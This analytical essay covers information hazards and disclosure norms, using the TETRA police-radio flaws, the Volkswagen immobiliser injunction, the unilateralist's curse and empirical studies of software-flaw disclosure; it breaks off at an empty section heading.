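# Information hazards: the case for withholding dangerous knowledge and the risk that it silences criticism

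## What is an information hazard?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. For example, a burglar might learn when a family is on holiday, or a hostile state might learn how a weapon works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in 2011, and people in biosecurity, computer security and artificial intelligence (AI) now use it when they argue over what researchers should publish. They disagree because openness also protects people, by letting others check published findings and letting users stop trusting equipment that does not work.

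Police radio is an example of the conflict. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use a radio standard called TETRA, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued in 1995. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret, and manufacturers could see them only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. In 2021 researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy, set out to recover the algorithms from a radio. They found five vulnerabilities and rated two of them critical. One of those two was a hidden step in an algorithm called TEA1, which cut the key from the 80 bits buyers believed it had to 32. Each bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the hidden step made the search about 280 trillion times shorter. According to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization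 That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the researchers needed less than a minute on an ordinary laptop to find the key.

Publishing this would help eavesdroppers. Ports, airports and electricity companies relied on TEA1, and they could not simply switch to the stronger algorithm that European emergency services use. So Midnight Blue told the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre first, in December 2021, and manufacturers, police and intelligence agencies learned of the flaws over the following months. Dutch guidelines allow six months for flaws in hardware. The team waited more than a year and a half because the equipment was sensitive, the repairs were complicated and many owners were hard to find. Some owners could only learn of the problem from the news, which was a reason to publish eventually. In the summer of 2023 the researchers published the flaws and, in the conference paper *All cops are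 broadcasting*, the algorithms, but they did not release working attack code.

ETSI would have been more comfortable with silence. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the committee responsible for TETRA, told Zero Day that governments had strongly recommended secrecy for reasons of national security. He confirmed that TEA1 had a shorter key so that manufacturers could export it under the rules of the early 1990s, though he did not accept the word "backdoor". When the interviewer asked why nobody had told the customers, he answered that the algorithms were private. ETSI would have behaved in much the same way whether it was protecting police officers or its own reputation, so this doesn't prove which motive it had, and customers had no way to tell.

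The case against secrecy is also a bit weaker here than it looks. Murgatroyd pointed out that every flaw except the one in TEA1 was in the public part of the standard, so the hidden algorithms cannot fully explain why nobody reported those flaws for a quarter of a century. Midnight Blue, however, thinks the secrecy kept researchers away from TETRA altogether. When ETSI (2023) first responded, on 24 July, it knew of no attack on a working network, although Midnight Blue warned that such attacks would be hard or impossible to detect. By November ETSI's members had agreed to make the algorithms public, and ETSI (2023) was arguing that open scrutiny lets people find flaws before equipment is widely used.

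### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excludes falsehoods, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because much of the harm they do is already obvious. He also excludes orders, such as a dictator's proclamation of an invasion, because the harm they do doesn't come from anyone learning a fact.

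The harm may fall on the person who learns the fact or on somebody else. According to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, some readers mistakenly use the term only for knowledge that harms the person who has it. Such cases are a small part of what the term covers, and people worry most about cases in which one person's knowledge endangers many others.

Information can be hazardous even if it never causes harm. According to Convergence Analysis, a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, but there must be a specific reason to expect harm. Without some such limit, the label would apply to all of biology and be uninformative. Where people merely think the possibility of harm is worth keeping in mind, Convergence Analysis suggests the weaker phrase "potential information hazard".

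A hazard is also always a hazard *to* someone. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, he can reasonably call that an information hazard because it could harm him. Bostrom would not count it as a risk from anyone else's point of view, since justice may require that harm.

### How the information travels

Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which people pass on the information and, separately, by the kind of harm that results. He lists six forms, of which data, ideas and attention matter most for publication.

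A **data hazard** lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the code for a burglar alarm. An **idea hazard** lies in a general idea, which can be dangerous even without such details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Seeing someone else succeed can be enough to prompt a rival to try, because the rival then knows the goal is achievable. Similarly, if one pupil mentions that exam questions repeat every three years, the others can work out which questions to expect.

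An **attention hazard** can arise from facts that are already public. Everyone on a street may know that one house has a broken lock, but a notice in the local paper still makes a burglary more likely. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, so a defender who discusses the worst ones in public shortens the search. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Some scientists already write with this in mind. One passage in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately has no citations, because each link to a public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier to find, but this also means that readers cannot check the passage.

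Bostrom's other three forms are less familiar. A **template hazard** arises when people copy an example without anyone stating a lesson, as when a boy picks up his older brother's bad habits. A **signalling hazard** arises when an action reveals something about the person who does it. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it would make colleagues doubt their judgement, and the subject then goes without good research. An **evocation hazard** arises from the way information is presented. A vivid account of an accident can distress a reader who could have read a dry report of the same facts without distress.

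### What kind of harm it does

Bostrom's grouping by effect is easiest to take in through examples, most of them his own.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | An enemy or competitor gains an advantage | A rival applicant knows more and gets the job |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | A market or a shared expectation breaks down | Only sellers know which used cars are bad, so buyers offer little and owners of good cars stop selling |
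| Risks of irrationality and error | A true fact meets a bias, a temptation or a false belief | A recovering alcoholic reads a loving description of a wine |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Knowledge spoils something that depended on ignorance | A relative gives away the result of a recorded football match |
| Risks from information technology | A system fails, or works as designed and serves a bad purpose | A later government turns a database of citizens against its critics |
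| Risks from development | Progress in a field gives people new power to do damage | Basic research in physics prepares the way for the atomic bomb |

This definition is very broad. It includes *ideological hazards*, where a truth does harm in combination with what somebody already believes. Bostrom imagines a man who obeys everything in a certain scripture but does not yet know that it tells him to drink sea water; an accurate report of the text could make him ill. The definition also includes *intellectual property hazards*, where a firm becomes less competitive because a rival has learned its methods, even if customers benefit. It even covers spoilers and the *embarrassment hazard*, the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts about someone become known.

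So information can be a hazard to someone without being a danger to the public. The radio flaws exposed police officers to criminals and the standard's owner to embarrassment. A spokesman could have correctly called the findings an information hazard for either reason without revealing whom he wanted to protect, which leaves the term open to abuse.

Embarrassment may not be a purely private matter, however, so it is too soon to strike it off the list. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. After the committee adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seemed to voice less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. If that is right, the fear of looking foolish harmed the public as well.

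People need a narrower definition for practical purposes. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes the term "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to create a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The wording comes largely from US government policy on biological research. This definition excludes spoilers and embarrassing information, but someone still has to judge what counts as "significant".

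### A hazard is not a verdict

Calling something an information hazard means there is a harm to weigh against the benefits, but leaves open which is greater. Bostrom says he is making a catalogue and has not tried to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

Bostrom writes that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When a response is needed, secrecy is only one option. People can also spend less on certain kinds of research, insure against the consequences, or present the facts more calmly. Sometimes they should share more information, because the danger comes from partial knowledge and a fuller account may remove it. Bostrom also notes that policies to restrict information have often served special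 interests.

Bostrom also argues that customs of truthful reporting are fragile and that each convenient exception may weaken them. He calls this kind of threat a *norm hazard* and thinks it may be the strongest reason for nearly unlimited freedom of speech. People who use the term "information hazard" to defend secrecy tend to leave this part out. On this view, a person could take information hazards entirely seriously and still conclude that almost everything should be made public.

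Atanda and colleagues' procedure separates identifying a hazard from deciding how to handle it. Reviewers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, then use the two ratings to place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. Riskier work may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and an institution would stop a project only in rare, extreme cases. A RAND researcher who says "this is a hazard" therefore starts a discussion of how to respond, and full publication remains an option.

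### Misinformation, secrets and private data

Information hazards get confused with misinformation, state secrets and private data. *Misinformation* is false, so it falls outside Bostrom's definition, although a true story only half told is harder to classify. A *state secret* is whatever a government has decided to protect. Officials can classify harmless information, and many dangerous facts are available in public libraries. *Private data* concerns a particular person, who may have a claim over it whether or not anyone could use it to do harm. It can also be an information hazard, as when one of the TETRA flaws let an outsider identify and track individual radio users.

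A *trade secret* has value to a firm because competitors do not have it. Some trade secrets are also information hazards, and this overlap causes confusion, as it did in a dispute over car keys. In 2012 Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege found a serious weakness in Megamos Crypto, an algorithm in the device that stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. Volkswagen had installed the device in millions of cars. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), the researchers informed the chip's maker that November, but Volkswagen heard of their planned paper only the following May. In June 2013 the High Court in London barred them from publishing it as written. The judge acknowledged academic freedom but weighed against it "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

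That is an argument from hazard, but the legal claim was breach of confidence. The researchers had worked from commercial software, and a lawyer's commentary, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), explains that the judge found the software's origins "murky" and thought the algorithm's owners would probably win at trial. The confidentiality claim and the fear of car theft both supported the injunction, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone. By contrast, a Dutch court in 2008 let researchers publish flaws in a chip for public-transport cards. *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities*, in The Conversation, reports that Volkswagen allowed the paper to be published two years after the English injunction, with only minor redactions. Perhaps the danger had never been as great as the company claimed, or perhaps the delay had given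 the company time to protect its cars.

### Terms for publishing and withholding

Most fields that handle dangerous findings have *disclosure norms*, which are rules or customs about who may publish what, in how much detail, when and to whom. The best-established one in computer security is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public, who hear about it after a repair or a deadline. According to Communications of the ACM, the usual deadlines are six weeks for software and six months for hardware. AI has no norm as well established as this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that researchers who find ways around a model's safeguards lack a safe and reliable channel for telling the company.

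*Red-teaming* means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or in the public interest, to find its weaknesses. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* cites a 2024 review by Michael Feffer and colleagues, who found that red-teaming exercises for generative AI varied widely in purpose, method and reporting. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a product unless they know what the testers tried, and companies often call those details hazardous.

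*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. In the life sciences, *Biosecurity in an age of open science* separates biosafety, which concerns accidents, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse. Publication matters mainly for biosecurity. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the main security concern is increasingly biological information rather than biological materials, and that existing controls are poorly suited to information. Once a method is published, a laboratory can no longer restrict access to it as it can with stored materials.

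*Managed access* is a middle course between publishing sensitive material and withholding it. Only vetted people receive the material, on stated terms. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a version of this. They wanted to share the broad lessons of risk models widely but share detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

Each of these arrangements needs someone to decide how dangerous a finding is, and whoever decides often has a stake in the answer. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, observe that AI firms often control the evidence about the risks of their own systems and may have incentives to conceal it. If nobody specifies who decides and by what criteria, an exception for hazardous findings can become what *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026)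 calls "a cover for selective opacity". The remaining questions are when it is right to withhold a true finding, and how anyone who has never seen the finding could tell when withholding it is wrong.

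## Why restrict the publication of true and useful findings?

Scientists ordinarily presume that they should publish what they find, so anyone who wants to withhold a finding has to give a reason. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described this presumption as one of four norms that bind scientists and called it "communism", meaning common ownership. Because every discovery builds on other people's work, it belongs to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, for example, but neither he nor his heirs ever had a right to decide who could use it. Scientists disapprove of secrecy even when the motive isn't bad. The eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish kept important discoveries to himself, perhaps out of modesty, and Merton quotes Aldous Huxley's complaint that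 such a man seems selfish.

Merton described what scientists expect of one another, which doesn't show that they are right to expect every finding to be published. He wrote in 1942, when the United States was starting to build an atomic bomb in secret. He later added a footnote observing that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work.

The norm has practical advantages too. When a laboratory publishes its methods, others can repeat the experiment and catch mistakes. Publishing a flaw in a product puts pressure on the maker to fix it. Openness also lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold those laboratories to account.

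The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a more general defence in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence an opinion may be wrong about it, and that people discover their mistakes by hearing objections. So we are entitled to rely on a belief only if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has succeeded. Mill thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Some authorities suppress an opinion because they think it harmful, whether or not it is true. Mill replied that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and people need to hear both sides of that too.

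People who want to withhold a dangerous finding usually agree that it is true, so the most relevant part of Mill's argument is his fear that suppressing a truth would deny the public the chance to exchange error for truth. Someone who never learns how to make a toxin is not left with a false belief about toxins. But someone who hears only that a finding is "too dangerous to publish" cannot check that judgement, so Mill's objection applies in full.

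Almost everyone accepts some exceptions to the presumption of openness. Bostrom lists several: we keep some facts from jurors so that they stay impartial, conceal how individuals voted, and don't tell patients in a drug trial who is taking the placebo. People disagree about whether dangerous research should also be an exception.

### The premises for an exception

People who argue for restriction usually start from the fact that publication is irreversible. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that a single well-meaning scientist can make a dangerous technique permanently public. A laboratory that withholds a finding can still publish it later, which is useful if people expect to learn more in the meantime, such as whether a vaccine works.

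However, waiting can also do permanent harm. If a patient dies because her doctors had not heard of a treatment, publishing it a year later will not help her. Irreversibility is a good reason for delay when the worst result of publishing is far worse than that of waiting, but a much weaker one when the two are similar.

Defenders of restriction also point out that the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Mill thought that if a man knows a bridge may be unsafe, others should not force him back from it, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the danger. But Mill limited this freedom to risks people take for themselves. A scientist who publishes a way to make a virus spread more easily puts strangers at risk, so she can't defend herself by saying she accepted the danger. If she withholds her work, however, those strangers go without its benefits, and they didn't agree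 to that either, just as TETRA's customers never agreed to rely on a weakened key. Their lack of consent is a reason to consider their interests, and it could count for or against secrecy.

The last premise is that the person who decides whether to publish benefits from publishing. Merton noted that scientists get recognition only if they publish, which is why they fight so bitterly over who was first. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) still describes researchers as trading effort for priority and reputation. So a scientist who publishes a dangerous paper receives the credit, while other people bear nearly all of the risk. *Inoculating science* adds that these incentives discourage scientists from asking for advice early on, when a colleague could still talk them out of a dangerous experiment. None of this requires bad faith, since scientists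 can honestly overrate the importance of their own work.

These premises give researchers a reason to consult someone else before publishing something dangerous. I don't think they justify secrecy by themselves, and most people who hold them agree. To justify withholding a finding, one also has to show that publishing it would help people do harm more than it would help others prevent it.

### Attackers and defenders

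In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out how to compare these two effects. They borrow the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon makes attack or defence easier, and apply the same question to a piece of knowledge.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and years of training. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it.

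Which attackers a publication helps depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps capable teams that had narrowly missed it. Ready-made code helps people with less skill, since experts could write their own from the paper. The trained weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, help people who cannot afford the training. So a researcher may be able to publish the insight and withhold the tools, or the reverse, depending on which attackers worry her.

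Defenders, too, may already know of a finding, and they need the skill to use it. But they must also find a remedy and get it to everyone who is exposed. Shevlane and Dafoe think fields differ most in this respect.

Software is the favourable case for publication, because disclosing a flaw after a short delay leaves most users safer. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Keeping the flaw secret also protects users less than it seems to, because attackers have a fair chance of finding it themselves. Software has a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

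The case for publishing flaws is weaker for locks than for software, because locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed that in many large buildings somebody with one ordinary key could work out the master key that opens every door. He wrote that no simple and completely effective remedy existed, short of giving up master keys. Building owners find master keys useful, and somebody would have to change the locks by hand in every affected building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Each side was following a rule that made sense in its own field, since computer-security researchers publish flaws because others can repair them, while repairing locks is slow and expensive.

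For some biological research, defenders may have no remedy. Scientists have tried and failed for decades to make vaccines for some viruses, including HIV, and publishing a way to make such a virus would do little for defence. But Shevlane and Dafoe see a possible reason to publish if doctors could develop a treatment in a reasonable time. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because knowledge of the weapon barely helps anyone protect against it. For example, a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but not build better bunkers.

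Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly to warn AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from computer security. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a telephone company would have to monitor calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on reasoning and examples, not on a count of cases.

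They also leave out all benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, better medicine and public oversight of science. A finding could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

Lewis and colleagues reach a similar position for biotechnology. They advise researchers to consider how much a piece of new information would help good and bad actors, then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

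### A worked example

The expected harm from publishing a weakness depends heavily on how quickly defenders can repair it. Suppose, as an invented example, that misuse of a finding would do 1,000 units of harm, and that publishing it raises the annual probability of misuse by one percentage point. Each year of exposure then adds 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 units, of expected harm. The exposure ends when defenders repair the weakness or when attackers would have discovered it anyway, because after that the publication makes no difference.

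If no repair is possible and attackers would rediscover the finding in two years, publication causes 20 units of harm. If defenders can repair the weakness in three months, it causes 2.5. Suppose that publication also brings 15 units of benefit. The researcher should withhold the finding in the first situation, because publishing would do 5 units of net harm. In the second, the researcher should publish it for a net benefit of 12.5 units, even though the finding is equally dangerous. With these numbers, publication breaks even if the exposure lasts 18 months.

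Coordinated disclosure can be better than immediate publication, but it needs a deadline. Suppose, in the same example, that the benefit of 15 builds up evenly over the two years. A researcher who tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after a three-month repair avoids the harm of 2.5 and loses about 1.9 units of benefit, so waiting is slightly better. But if the manufacturer would take a year to make the repair in private and only three months under public pressure, waiting loses 7.5 units of benefit to avoid a harm of 2.5, and the researcher should have published at once. A deadline puts some of that pressure on the manufacturer without immediately revealing the flaw to attackers.

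### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people know the same dangerous fact, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will publish too much even if every member is unbiased and wants only the common good.

Suppose that publishing a finding has a true value of −1, meaning it does slightly more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate is positive publishes.

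A person's estimate is positive only if their error is greater than +1, which is more than one standard deviation above the average. That happens about 16% of the time, so one person working alone has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake and an 84% chance of holding back. With five people who judge independently, the finding stays secret only if all five hold back. The probability of that is 0.84^5, or about 0.42, which leaves a 58% chance that somebody publishes. With ten people, the chance is 82%. In general, if *V* is the true value, *N* the number of people and *F*(*x*) the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the chance of publication is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

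The group's estimates centre on −1, so the group is right on average, but its most optimistic member decides the outcome. The larger the group, the further that member is likely to be from the truth. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known how it works until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine the *Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. They more readily condemn Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have released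 rabbits there, and it took only one of them to cause the harm.

Letting more people stop a publication produces the same error in reverse. Suppose a finding is truly worth +1, and any member of the group can veto it. A person now vetoes it by mistake when the error in their estimate is below −1, which also happens 16% of the time. The most pessimistic member decides the outcome, so a group of five suppresses the useful finding in 58% of cases and a group of ten in 82%. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two situations as formally equivalent and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example, although they grant that some of those vetoes simply reflect national interests. A university that lets any one of ten officials block a paper will mostly be suppressing good work, though it may think it is being ten times as careful. This assumes that the officials are honest, and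 a later section discusses dishonest ones.

People can reduce both errors by pooling their judgements. If the group of five decides by majority vote, it errs only when at least three members make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 3%, whether the mistake is publishing a bad finding or suppressing a good one. Pooling is harder when the facts are secret, because the group might need to share the details to discuss them, and sharing them may be the act in dispute.

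Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that a person acting alone could imagine how the others would vote and act on the result, or demand a larger margin before acting. In one version of their model, a person should publish only if her estimate of the finding's value is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. In the case above, the second threshold cuts the chance that any of the four publishes a finding worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a finding worth +1 still gets published 94% of the time. That seems worthwhile, but she needs some idea of how many other people know about the finding.

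The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent and that everyone is aiming at the common good. Both assumptions often fail. If all ten people read and believe the same newsletter, they are closer to one judge than ten, so their agreement offers little reassurance. The percentages also do not apply to a company that withholds a finding to protect its sales, because it is acting in its own interest, not misjudging the common good.

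### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that dissidents and eccentrics brought about much of what we now call progress, over the protests of their contemporaries. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret.

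*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis to the list, and argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, from loyalty to fear of prison. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a publication should point to the specific harm it would do rather than rely on a general suspicion of people who act alone. I think this is right, within limits. The curse is a reason for a researcher to discount her own optimism, but she can't use it to determine whether a particular finding is dangerous.

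The replies are decent but not decisive. We may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others. The vote can also include people who don't hold the secret. Ellsberg might have won a vote among the citizens whose government was misleading them, and it seems fairer to count people who will live with the result. And past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse helped by counteracting their timidity. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that excuse may be weaker today.

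Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if she suspects side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He worries about the curse where there is no such protection, namely in rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies. Publishing a dangerous method can involve all three, and it can't be undone if a later check finds a problem.

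### Rights, rediscovery and guesswork

Another objection is that predicted harm should not override researchers' right to inquire and to share what they learn. Mill supplies the main argument for it, warning that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier to commit. He accepted that authorities could punish someone for telling an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house that corn-dealers starve the poor, but he wanted the same opinion left alone when it merely circulates in the press. A scientific paper is much more like the press case.

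Defenders of restriction can find some support in Mill's treatment of poisons. He opposed banning them because they have useful purposes, and he thought that requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make them too hard to get. Instead, he suggested that sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Managed access applies roughly this idea to information. The comparison isn't perfect, because a file doesn't run out as a bottle of poison does, so one careless recipient can do more damage.

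Mill's demand that people be able to contest a judgement of harm is harder to meet. I think defenders of restriction can often meet it for a data hazard, because a laboratory can withhold a genetic sequence and still let critics argue in public about whether the research was safe or worthwhile. But critics can hardly argue about the danger of an idea hazard without stating the idea. So on Mill's terms, the case for restriction is weakest when somebody wants to suppress a whole line of thought, which is also when outsiders are least able to spot a mistake.

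Another objection is that somebody else will publish the finding anyway, and this is often true. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery. Eighty years later, after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile.

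Shevlane and Dafoe give two answers to this objection. First, people who raise it tend to think of the most capable attackers. A government's scientists may be able to repeat the work, but many criminals can't, and publication helps them. Second, each researcher should ask what rule she would want the whole field to follow. If every laboratory publishes because another one will, together they produce a result that none of them may have wanted. I find the first answer more convincing. The second is a good argument for agreeing on a rule, but it is less help to a researcher whose rivals haven't agreed to one.

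People who bring up rediscovery tend to overlook that it reduces the benefits of publishing as well as the harm. In the invented example without a repair, publishing did 10 units of harm a year and brought a benefit of 15 units spread over two years, or 7.5 a year. If a rival will publish in six months, the harm from going first falls to 5 units but the benefit falls to 3.75, so publishing is still the worse choice. Early rediscovery makes the decision matter less without changing which option is better. A quick repair can change which option is better, because it ends the harm while the benefits continue.

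The last and most serious objection is that nobody knows the numbers. The probability of 1% a year was invented, and for a real finding an expert might as easily say 0.1% or 10%. With two years of exposure, the expected cost would then be 2 units or 200, against a benefit of 15. Evidence on the effects of publication, covered in the next section, narrows this range less than one would like. Even Rotblat, who knew as much as almost anyone alive, changed his mind twice. When war broke out, he decided that the risk of a German bomb justified telling his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project.

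Defenders of withholding rightly reply that publishing also relies on uncertain estimates. But some of them argue that the high estimates should dominate the decision. If probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, the average is 3.7%, the expected harm is 74, and the researcher should withhold. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can abuse it to suppress almost anything. The unknown benefits of publishing may also be just as large.

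People can often judge the things that matter most without putting a number on them. A biologist may know that a virus has no vaccine without knowing how likely an attack is. A programmer can usually say whether a repair will take a week or a year. These judgements won't settle close cases, but they are enough to distinguish a typical software flaw from a method for making an untreatable virus.

Uncertainty also makes it more important that nobody decides alone. Armstrong points out that when data are scarce, people's estimates vary more, which worsens the curse. If the standard deviation in the earlier calculation is 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of five people publishes the harmful finding rises from 58% to 84%, and the chance that at least one of five people with a veto blocks the useful finding rises by the same amount.

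## Does publishing dangerous knowledge lead to harm?

Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which researchers would publish some dangerous findings at random, keep the others secret and count the victims. Researchers have instead measured the effects of publication where harm is common enough to count, mainly in software. For biology, they have had to make do with captured documents and tests on novices.

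### Software flaws before and after disclosure

A *zero-day attack* exploits a software flaw before the flaw becomes public. These attacks are hard to study because victims seldom notice them at the time. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for past attacks in the records of the antivirus company Symantec, where they worked. The records showed which program files 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. They took malicious files that Symantec had later linked to particular flaws and looked up when each file first appeared in the records. If a file had appeared before its flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

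They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not kept these flaws from attackers. It may have kept most of the attacks small, because attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. But there were large exceptions, such as the Conficker worm, which spread to about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

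After security flaws were disclosed, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Attackers also began exploiting flaws they had not used before. Of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later exploited, 42% were attacked within 30 days of disclosure.

The top of that range probably overstates the effect, because Bilge and Dumitras compared downloads of malicious files before disclosure with antivirus detections afterwards. A detection also means that Symantec's software had recognised the file, so a thousandfold rise in attacks need not mean a thousandfold rise in damage. And since attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, the comparison can't show what happens when someone publishes a flaw that no attacker has found.

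Disclosure may also not have caused all of the rise in attacks. Makers usually release a repair on the day of disclosure or soon after, and attackers can sometimes work out the flaw by studying the repair. Some of the new attacks would therefore have come even if the maker had released the repair without explaining it.

However, disclosure seems to make manufacturers repair flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to manufacturers. They found that disclosure made a manufacturer 137% more likely to issue a repair, and that instant disclosure brought the repair forward by almost 29 days. Manufacturers also repaired severe flaws sooner and responded more slowly when CERT/CC was not involved. People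 did not choose at random which flaws to disclose, so part of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that is published early. These figures are from a conference paper, and Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) returned to the question in a journal article, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

A rough calculation can weigh the two findings against each other. Suppose attackers already know of a flaw, and disclosure multiplies their attacks by ten but brings the repair forward by 29 days. If the maker needs *T* days after disclosure to repair the flaw, users face ten times the usual attacks for *T* days instead of the usual attacks for *T* + 29 days. Disclosure then reduces the total number of attacks only if *T* is less than about three days. If disclosure only doubles attacks, the limit is 29 days. Both limits favor disclosure because they assume that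 everyone installs the repair at once, and many users put it off.

That fits the case for a disclosure deadline as well as the case for secrecy, because Bilge and Dumitras note that manufacturers give priority to flaws that are public *or about to become so*. Disclosure also destroys the value of a secret flaw to the people who hold it. Some buyers of attack code pay in instalments and stop paying once a repair exists. But attackers may also hurry to use a flaw before it is disclosed. In 2011 the people who broke into the security company RSA sent their malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public.

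Researchers have not agreed on whether disclosure does more good than harm. Bilge and Dumitras cite one team that concluded it improves security and another researcher who did not find equally strong evidence in a smaller dataset. Bilge and Dumitras did not claim to have settled the question, and they called for measurements of how quickly users install patches. Their data are also old. Many devices now update automatically, which should help defenders, but attackers also have better tools.

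### What news coverage does to imitation

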